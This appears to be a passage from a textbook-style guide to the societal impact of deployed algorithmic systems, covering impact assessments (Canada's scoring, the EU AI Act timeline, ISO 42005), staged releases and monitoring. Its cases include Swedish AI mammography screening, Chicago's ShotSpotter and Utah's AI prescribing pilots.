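Early adopters' experience is the easiest evidence to get, but it can be badly misleading. The first driver in the example saves 18 minutes, but once every driver uses the system, each trip takes 12 minutes longer. Pilots are still useful for measuring how people respond, such as how often hotel managers accept a recommended rate, and a team can put those figures into a simulation. A supplier, unlike a single customer, can release its product to all users in some towns and none in others, which would show the effects of wide adoption while they are still local.

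### Who can change the outcome

| | What the designer controls | What one deployer can do | What needs regulators or joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Whose data the software uses, and how easily a customer can reject its price | Refuse to share private data, and set its own limits on prices | Limits on high prices that arise without an agreement |
| Hiring | Whether all customers get the same ranking | Have people review some applicants whom the tool rejects | Counting applicants whom many employers reject |
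| Navigation | Which roads the app suggests, and to how many drivers | Little, unless it has a large share of drivers | Closures, tolls and rules for all apps |

A designer has the most power when many customers depend on its product. In the hiring example, a supplier could offer the two employers different models, each with a 70% chance of recognising the outstanding applicant. If the models' mistakes were independent, at least one employer would hire her 91% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve when models are trained on similar data, but even partly different mistakes would help.

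If every driver used the same app, it could show the back street to one driver in ten, in rotation, and bring the average journey down to 49.9 minutes. A small app cannot do this. If an app serving 10% of drivers hid the street while its rivals showed it, its own users' journeys would rise from 62 minutes to 63.5, and those of its rivals' users would fall to 59. Because hiding the street would hurt the app's own users and help its competitors, a town that wants a lasting change has to close the street or charge drivers to use it. A court can still overturn such a measure, as a state judge did with Leonia's rule later in 2018.

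Joint action is riskier in pricing, because competitors who agree on what to charge are forming a cartel, so the task falls to regulators. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators survey which pricing software petrol stations use, and test programs in simulated markets before release. New York tried a broader remedy, a law against landlords' use of rent-setting software. A federal judge has temporarily blocked part of the law after finding RealPage "marginally" likely to show that it restricts free speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

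## Carrying out an impact assessment

By this stage a deployer may have a local accuracy test, a trial with staff, some misuse cases, an STPA map of unsafe actions and a simulation of wider effects. Different people produced these findings and measured different things, so a manager cannot add them up. An impact assessment turns them into estimates of how many people each harm would affect and how badly. It also sets out what the deployer will do about each harm and names the person who decides whether to go ahead.

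### The steps, with a benefits-fraud tool as an example

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and wants software that scores each claim for likely fraud. The assessment team first sets the scope, which includes the exact version of the software, the decision it will influence and what staff do as a result. The software would pick 2,000 claims a year for staff to check. The city currently stops a household's payments during a check. The scope should include this practice, even though the supplier has no part in it, because it would cause most of the harm.

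The team then lists the affected groups, such as claimants, their children, their landlords and the caseworkers who make the checks. People who are entitled to benefits but might be afraid to claim them also belong on the list. For each group, the team writes down the possible harms, using its own tests and incident databases.

Likelihood is how often a harm would happen. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Suppose the local test suggests that 800 of the 40,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the software would flag 400 of those along with 1,600 honest ones. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged households falls into serious rent arrears when its payments stop, the harm reaches 160 households a year.

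The team then sets out measures to reduce the harm and estimates the remaining risk, which is the harm it still expects with those measures in place. The city could require a caseworker to phone the claimant and find evidence of deception before stopping any payment. If caseworkers still wrongly stop payments to 5% of the 1,600 honest households, 80 lose their payments for a time and about eight fall into serious arrears.

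An extract from the finished assessment might look like this:

| Harm | Likelihood and severity | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest households lose payments after a false alarm | 160 a year in serious arrears; hard to reverse | Phone call and evidence before any payment stops | About eight households a year |
| Honest people with irregular pay face more checks | Flagged twice as often as others in the local test; moderate | Supplier changes how the software handles earnings | Flagged 1.3 times as often in a second test |
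| Another agency obtains the scores for immigration checks | Unknown; severe | Contract forbids sharing, and the city deletes scores after 90 days | A court could still order disclosure |
| Records show fraud only where the software looks | Almost certain; moderate | Staff also check 200 random claims a year | Low |
| Eligible people stop claiming | Unknown; severe | Advice charities report what they hear, and the city tracks new claims | Unknown until the first review |

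The team should not average these rows into one score, because a low risk of distorted records does not help a family facing eviction. It should also leave "unknown" entries unchanged. A team under pressure may be tempted to replace them with "low", which would hide two of the most important questions from the decision-maker.

Comparing the software with the current method can change the conclusion. Suppose staff now choose 2,000 claims by simple rules and find 300 frauds, so they also check 1,700 honest households. Stopping payments during those checks already pushes about 170 households a year into arrears. The phone call would cut that to eight or nine without any software. The software itself would add 100 more detected frauds, which the city has to weigh against the other four rows.

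The person who signs off needs the authority to refuse and should not be the manager whose budget depends on the savings. In this case the city's chief executive might approve the tool on condition that the phone rule is in force and the change for irregular pay has passed its test. The document should give a review date, perhaps six months after launch, and require an earlier review if the software or its use changes.

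### Canada's scores, the EU's questions and the ISO standard

Since 2020, most Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before automating all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is an online questionnaire with about 100 questions. Roughly 65 add points for risk, based on factors such as whether the people affected are vulnerable and whether the decision is easy to reverse. The others give credit for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and testing for bias.

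The risk points, as a share of the maximum, give the raw score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off it:

final score = raw score × 0.85

| Level | Final score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High, and hard to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, and irreversible |

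The level determines the safeguards. At levels I and II, software may make the decision alone, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Suppose a federal department assessed a fraud tool like the city's and got a raw score of 56%, which is level III. If it earned 80% of the mitigation points, the score would fall to 47.6%, which is level II, so a person would no longer have to make the final decision. With 79%, it would get no reduction. Departments answer their own questionnaires, so one just short of 80% has a strong reason to look for another point. The government publishes the results, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

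The EU AI Act requires some deployers of AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has no score. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they deploy most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. It also covers deployers that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often; who is likely to be affected; the specific risks to those people; the human oversight; and what they will do if harm occurs. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, according to the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024).

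The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives voluntary guidance on the whole process, including when to assess, who should take part, how to record the results and when to repeat the assessment. It covers benefits and harms, and includes foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Each organisation sets its own scales and decides which uses need closer scrutiny.

| | Canada | EU | ISO/IEC 42005 |
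|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding on most federal departments | Binding from December 2027 | None |
| **Result** | Score and level | Written answers | Written record |
| **Who sees it** | The public | The regulator; public bodies also publish a summary | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| **Outside approval** | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for level IV | None required | None required |

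A city could use all three together, with the ISO standard to organise the work, Canada's questions to check for gaps and the EU's headings to arrange its answers. Canada's score can help the city decide how much scrutiny a project needs, but it is a poor guide to whether the project should go ahead, because it doesn't measure the benefits or the alternatives.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

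The EU has postponed the fundamental rights assessment. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to start. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

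| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including one on harmful social scoring, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make fake intimate pictures of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; generators already on sale before August must mark their output |
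| **2 December 2027** | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring, including the fundamental rights assessment |
| **2 August 2028** | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| **2 August 2030** | Deadline for existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The three dates in bold are still to come. The postponement also covers the Act's duties on foreseeable misuse and human oversight, so developers and deployers of high-risk systems do not have to meet those yet. The duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI still applies, but it is now weaker. Organisations have to support their staff in learning about AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

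A city that started using the fraud tool today would therefore have no duty yet under the AI Act to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The city could wait until August 2030 unless the tool's design changed significantly after December 2027. A private deployer of an older system, such as a bank with a credit model, may never have to comply if the design stays the same and the system is not meant for public authorities. This gives organisations a reason to launch before the deadline.

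Other duties already apply. The ban on social scoring might cover a fraud tool that judged claimants by unrelated behaviour, such as their social media posts. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires an impact assessment whenever the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk stays high despite the planned measures, the deployer must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing, a stronger check than any in Article 27.

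The EU cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give more time, since the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, worries instead that the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk could become a loophole, and wants regulators to apply it narrowly.

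The new law also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment. It requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, but deployers do not have to wait for it. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) proposes the main elements of a template. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the assessment in five phases.

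### How well people foresee harm

All of these schemes rely on people being able to foresee harm when asked. Researchers have built several tools to help, including AHA! (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), Farsight (Zijie Wang and colleagues, 2024), ECHO (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) and RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026).

| Tool | How it works | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
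| AHA! | Combines each affected group with each way the AI could go wrong, then asks online workers and a language model what harm might follow | Online workers, and nine professionals in responsible AI | 4,113 harms for five uses of AI; people and model together gave more varied answers than either alone |
| Farsight | Shows developers news of related incidents and suggests harms while they build | 42 people building AI prototypes | They became better at identifying harms without help |
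| ECHO | Asks people to pick likely harms from short stories about biased systems | 251 students and ChatGPT-4 | A map of expected harms in diagnosis and hiring |
| RiskLens | Finds past incidents that resemble a new product | 21 graduate students and researchers | They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities |

None of these studies compared people's predictions with the harms that later occurred. They measured how many harms people listed, how varied or plausible the lists were, or how people felt about their own work. A longer list is more likely to include a harm that later occurs, but it takes longer to review. Some of the professionals who tried AHA! said it could replace the problem of thinking up harms with the problem of sorting through them.

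The ECHO results also depend heavily on who answers. Most of the students were 18 to 25 and studied subjects such as computer science, and all had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. They mostly expected harms that a deployer could have guessed, with biased diagnosis damaging patients' health and biased hiring depriving applicants of opportunities. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether different kinds of bias led people to expect different harms. They found strong evidence of this in one of eight combinations of setting and affected party, and weak evidence in four more. They left out harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to particular design decisions.

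RiskLens came closest to being tested on whether it could anticipate future harm. Tang and colleagues built it with products and incidents recorded up to October 2024, then tried it on 150 products from the following 20 months. For each product, GPT-4o compared the past incident that RiskLens ranked most relevant with one chosen by a simpler text search. It picked RiskLens's incident for 128 products (85.3%). This shows that the ranking still worked on newer products, but nobody checked whether those products went on to cause similar harm. RiskLens had also been trained on relevance scores from GPT-4o, so it may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. In a sample of 50 earlier comparisons, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time.

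The students' higher ratings of their own plans are weaker evidence, because there was no comparison group and people who have just spent up to two hours on a plan will probably think it has improved.

A better study would store the predictions from perhaps 50 assessments and check them two years later. Suppose one team listed 20 harms, and four of them happened, along with two that nobody had listed. The team foresaw four of the six harms that occurred (67%), but only four of its 20 predictions came true (20%). These figures correspond to the sensitivity and positive predictive value of an alert. They would need careful interpretation, because the assessment may have led someone to prevent some of the harms. Canada's published assessments would be a good place to start.

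### What affected people raise

In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) watched 18 designers develop ideas and found that the designers recognised possible harms more readily than they described the good a product should do. However, designers tend to lack knowledge of the setting and to overlook the possibility that the people affected do not want the system at all.

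In 2025, journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described how Amsterdam tried to build a fair tool, Smart Check, for detecting welfare fraud. The city's engineers found that an early version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often, and they corrected this bias. A council that advises the city and includes people on benefits objected to treating applicants as suspects at all. In a live pilot, the software was biased against other groups and did no better than caseworkers, and the city dropped it. The council had not predicted that exact failure, but it had asked whether the tool was worth having, which the work on bias could not answer.

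People can criticise a system's design without technical training. Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to explain to homeless people, frontline workers and service providers how a US county's system allocated scarce housing. These groups questioned the system's goal, the choice of data and how staff used the system. A deployer who consults people only about the wording of a notice will miss these criticisms.

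Consultation also has limits. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States. Most knew that generative AI can produce false answers, but they were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. The survey was about chatbots, but claimants are likely to have the same gap in their knowledge of a fraud score they never see. The city should explain where its data come from before asking claimants what could go wrong. It should also pay them for their time.

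### Why an assessment may change nothing

Critics say that organisations fill in the forms to satisfy a rule, that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and that nobody has the power to stop it. New York City's law on hiring software provides some of the best evidence. Since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

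The audit mainly compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the software, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The ratio also does not measure whether the software can identify good workers.

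Few employers seem to have done even this much. Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and employers decide whether theirs qualifies. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

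The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates often do not know that software has screened them. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department.

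Canada has also published few assessments. In 2024 a register compiled by researchers at Western University listed about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, which had published only about 20 assessments. Many of the 300 uses did not need one because they played no part in administrative decisions, so it is unclear how many required assessments had not been published.

This is strong evidence against relying on duties that nobody enforces, but it does not show that a serious assessment is useless. It suggests that a regulator should keep a list of the organisations the rule covers and check a sample without waiting for complaints.

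Bias among the people writing an assessment is harder to remove. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose using outside assessors, who interview everyone from managers to affected communities and examine the data and test results. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, but the trial was too small to show that the method prevents harm. Outsiders may also lack access to important data, and an assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A city could reduce that problem by having its audit office choose and pay the assessor.

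The legal scholar Andrew Selbst supports compulsory assessments, although he expects profit and fear of liability to stop many companies from examining their projects as honestly as they should. He argues that regulators can still learn from the paperwork what developers tested and why they made their choices. That is a good argument for publishing assessments, or at least sending them to a regulator. But it does little for people harmed by a badly assessed system in the meantime, so the power to refuse a system also matters. Amsterdam's pilot is encouraging because officials stopped the tool after spending years on it.

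### The Collingridge dilemma

A more basic objection is that an assessment may come too early to have much evidence or too late to have much influence. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so established that change is slow and expensive. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI design, where technical commitments and an organisation's momentum make big changes unlikely once a concept is settled.

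The dilemma is weaker for many narrow systems than for a new technology. Michigan's false fraud accusations are public knowledge, so a city buying a fraud tool in 2026 should anticipate mismatched wage records. The city can also find errors by testing the tool locally before signing a long contract. The dilemma remains strong for effects that depend on many people changing their behaviour. For example, tests on past claims cannot show how many eligible families will stop applying once they hear that software is checking for fraud.

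Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can still correct after they discover a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For the city, that could mean a one-year contract with a right to leave, a usable copy of its own data, and enough trained staff to return to the old method. These safeguards cost money, and a supplier may charge more for them. They are most useful when the assessment has several rows marked "unknown".

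## Releasing in stages, watching for harm and withdrawing

An assessment with rows marked "unknown" can still support a decision to go ahead, provided the deployer starts small and can stop. Some harms appear only in use. Rare errors may take thousands of cases to turn up, and tests of a system's output won't show that it can use up staff time other people depend on. People also adjust to a system as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people distrust its later advice, so two hospitals with identical software could get different results if it made more mistakes at one of them in the first week.

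In a staged release, the deployer begins with a few people or places, compares them with a similar group without the system, and widens its use only if the results meet conditions set in advance. A hospital with eight wards might switch on a sepsis alert in two of them, chosen at random, for three months. It could plan to extend the alert if patients with sepsis get antibiotics at least 30 minutes sooner than on the other six wards, and to stop if patients without sepsis wait noticeably longer for a nurse. The second measure is easy to forget because it concerns patients the alert is not meant to help.

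### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial had a comparison group from the start. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

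The trial had already shown that radiologists found more cancers with AI, but not whether they also missed fewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in January, reports the final results. These therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

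| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support, compared with 93 without it, and 44% less reading for radiologists when AI was used.

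The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. Headlines about a 12% cut go too far, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Treating them early may have saved some women from worse disease later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Both kinds of detection raise measured sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for those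 still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless.

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls adopting it "a rather low bar", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. But the trial tested the software as part of a procedure in which two radiologists read the riskiest scans. A region that buys the software and then drops the second reading for all scans cannot assume it will get the same results.

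### Gunshot detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts, and software that recognises gunfire and locates it. An employee of the supplier checks each recording before the police send officers. After small trials, the last in 2016, Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The city began with the districts that had the most gun violence and extended the system after an evaluation.

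Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how the sensors affected police response to everyone else who needed help. They used freedom of information requests to get records from 2016 to 2022, and looked at 911 calls about immediate danger. For each district, they compared the change in response times after the sensors went live with the change in districts that had no sensors at the time. For example, if officers took 80 seconds longer to set out in a district with sensors and 20 seconds longer in one without, the sensors would account for 60 seconds of the increase, provided the two districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. Response times had followed similar trends before the sensors arrived, which supports that assumption.

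In the published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) report that for calls unrelated to gunfire, officers took 22% longer to set out and 13% longer to arrive, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In the draft, officers set out about one minute later, compared with an average of five minutes, and arrived about two minutes later, compared with an average of 13. Police made an arrest after about 3% of these calls, so the 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

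The likely reason is that the system sent three or four officers to each of about 70 places a day, where they spent around 20 minutes. That used some 75 hours of police time daily. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty. Gun-related arrests and the number of victims across the city did not measurably change.

The study has weaknesses. Officers did not record their arrival time for about 45% of calls, and the police opened new data centres in many districts at around the same time. Adjusting for the centres made little difference to the results. The results changed when the researchers left out the ten districts that never had sensors, but that left no comparison group after May 2018.

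An accuracy test would not have revealed these delays. The supplier advertised 97% accuracy for 2019 to 2021, a figure that nobody had independently tested. Even if the system had been 100% accurate, officers would still have spent 20 minutes at each scene. A more sensitive detector might have made the delays worse, because residents report only about 12% of gunfire and the system would have found more of the rest. Measuring how fast police reached shootings would also have been misleading, because studies have generally found that ShotSpotter speeds up the response to gunfire, according to researchers writing in Vital City. The delays affected people who had called about something else and had no reason to connect their wait with ShotSpotter.

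The city could have found the problem much sooner, since the staggered installation gave it a comparison group at no extra cost. But the delays took several months to build up, so the city would have had to wait between groups of districts. It would also have learned more by choosing the order at random than by starting with the most violent districts.

Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls then became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking, the supplier, replies in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this analysis had no peer review, no statistics and a blank methodology file, that its headline numbers do not follow from its own data, and that it ignored the seasons.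 These complaints are serious. Comparing areas that had sensors with areas that did not removes seasonal changes that affect the whole city, but not those that mainly affect violent districts. The complaints barely apply to the study by Topper and Ferrazares, who published in an academic journal and adjusted for the date of every call.

### An acne pilot in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The schedule for loosening oversight takes its rules from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its numbers from the company's announcement, as reported by Lund (2026) in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*.

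| Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to the 500th | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | Doctors review at least 10% of cases each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | – |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious harm to any patient and the state's written approval. To limit what can go wrong, the state also allows the software to prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and requires it to turn away or refer children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

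These limits are sensible, but a clean record over 500 patients is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the system later writes 2,000 prescriptions a month, and doctors recognise every serious error they look at.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that none occurs in the first 500 cases | Serious errors per month afterwards | Errors per month that a 10% sample misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2 | 1.8 |
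| 1 in 500 | 37% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 167 | 5% | 12 | 10.8 |

At a rate of 1 in 500, the system would make 48 serious errors a year and the sample would miss about 43. In a typical month, with four errors, there is a 66% chance that the sample contains none of them. Doctors would have to review about 53% of cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the four.

The rule about side effects should catch some of the others, because patients will complain of a burning rash. It will not catch errors patients don't notice, such as a missed suspicious mole in the face scan. The company could find more of these with the same effort by choosing more of the cases it reviews from those close to the software's limits, such as acne just below the severity that requires referral. A 10% sample is probably enough for skin creams, but it would be far too small for a drug that can kill.

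A system that agrees with doctors 93% of the time would still have a 29% chance of meeting the 95% target over 100 cases. Under the target, a disagreement about the strength of a cream also counts as much as one about a dangerous prescription. The target means little, too, unless one knows how often doctors agree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish both that rate and the system's rate of agreement with doctors.

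Utah had learned some of this from an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Nearly all of those could have been for one common, safe drug, so the state now requires 250 for each group of drugs. It has also removed two drugs from the list. In early data from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. After about three months, with a human still approving every renewal, the state had received no reports of serious harm but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

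In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to that pilot. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement and that the state should have consulted them before it signed the agreement. They warned that patients who keep renewing without a new assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates don't test that objection well, since a doctor who sees the same limited information may approve the same outdated drug. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals, so it can raise such criticism earlier.

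### What to monitor

After release, a deployer needs at least one measure for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | What to track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Accuracy over time, including a sample of cases the system did not flag | The right answer may come late, as with interval cancers |
| Oversight failure | How often staff override the system, and whether they were right | The rate alone cannot show whether anyone is checking |
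| Misuse | Logs of who used the system, where and why | People can give a false reason |
| Integration harm | Complaints, and results for people who never use the system | The people harmed may not know the cause |
| Societal effect | Prices, rejections or traffic across many organisations | One deployer sees only its own share |

The deployer should start recording these measurements before it switches the system on. Chicago's police already logged the time of every emergency call, but a hospital that wants to know whether an alert draws nurses away from other patients may have to start measuring those patients' waiting times.

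Each measure also needs a limit that triggers action and a person responsible for acting. Suppose a hospital gets 400 sepsis alerts a month, and about 22% are normally correct. If nothing has changed, the monthly figure will usually fall between 18% and 26% by chance. A month at 20% needs no action, but at 15% the person responsible should find out whether the patients, the records or the software have changed. Without a limit, staff may explain away each small decline until the system is much worse than the one they tested.

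It is hardest to choose which results to track for people outside the system, because almost anything could change for them. The best guide is what the system uses up. Gunshot alerts use officers' time, a fraud tool uses caseworkers' time, and a priority score for one group of patients uses appointments that other patients would have had.

### How appeals could have exposed the fault in Arkansas

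Routine monitoring could easily have missed the errors in Arkansas's home-care algorithm, which came to light only through a lawsuit. The software still produced a number of hours for each person, and the wrong numbers looked no different from correct ones.

The people affected had better information. Somebody with cerebral palsy whose care hours fell sharply, although their condition had not improved, knew that something was wrong but could not see the calculation. An appeal exposes a fault like this only if an official has to recalculate the result by hand from the written rules, instead of confirming that the software produced it.

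With that check, one person could probably have found the problem within days. At the Arkansas error rate of about 19%, the chance of finding no mistake in 20 randomly chosen cases is about 1.5%.

Appeals are also useful as data. Suppose people with cerebral palsy make up 3% of a programme but 15% of its appeals. A monthly count by diagnosis would make that obvious. Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* (2026) describes an American insurer that does something similar without AI. Each month, the team that writes its coverage rules receives a report on appeals and overturned decisions, and looks for patterns that might indicate a badly worded or outdated rule. The idea is sound, although the insurer's parent company commissioned the review that praises it.

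A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right, because the people most in need of care may be the least able to appeal. When an appeal reveals a fault in the software, the agency should recalculate everyone's result, including the results of people who never complained. It should also keep paying for the previous hours of care while an appeal is open, since a correction six months later cannot make up for the care someone has already missed.

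### Reporting incidents

Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to report within 24 hours any critical failure, data breach or severe harm to a patient. The report triggers an immediate pause, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Once the postponed duties under the EU AI Act apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

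Linking the report to an automatic pause is a good design because it protects patients without anyone first having to argue for a pause. But it also gives the company a reason to classify an event as less than severe. Utah reduces that risk by also requiring monthly reports, checking the main figures itself and having outside auditors examine the decision records.

Chicago's system would probably never have triggered an incident report, since it is ordinary for a police car to arrive two minutes late. A deployer therefore has to report trends as well as individual failures to whoever oversees the system.

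### Who can stop a system, and why they often do not

Several people and institutions may have the power to withdraw a system. The Utah office can end a pilot at any time, for any reason. Chicago's mayor chose to end the gunshot contract. A court can forbid a practice, and a regulator can seek a recall, although Tesla's recall left the product in use with a modest change. All of these can take months or years, so the deployer also needs somebody on duty who can switch the system off at once without asking permission, and staff who know how to do the work without it.

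Organisations often keep a failing system, partly because its benefits are usually easier to see than its harms. When a gunshot alert leads officers to a wounded man, everyone involved knows it. But when answering alerts delays police by two minutes elsewhere, nobody can name the person who would have been safer if they had come sooner. An official who cancels the system may be blamed for the next shooting that nobody reports, while one who renews it will rarely be blamed for a slow response to a burglary.

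In June 2026, Chicago council members were still disputing the evidence against the city's shot detection system and were increasingly frustrated that the mayor had not replaced it, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Their frustration is reasonable, because withdrawing a system leaves the original problem unsolved, and a flawed system can be better than nothing. Withdrawal can also be difficult for practical reasons. The manager who bought the system may be the one who judges it, the contract may have years to run, and the staff who did the work before may have left.

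An expiry date helps with most of these. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla's agreement a 12-month term, and the state can extend such pilots at most twice, by a year each time. Each extension requires a decision, so the company has to justify continuing, whereas an ordinary contract that renews itself carries on until somebody makes a case for ending it.

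A deployer can also withdraw in stages. If Chicago had switched off its sensors a few districts at a time, in random order, it could have compared response times in districts with and without them over the same weeks. That would have answered most of the supplier's objections, and the city could have switched the sensors back on if the results had got worse.
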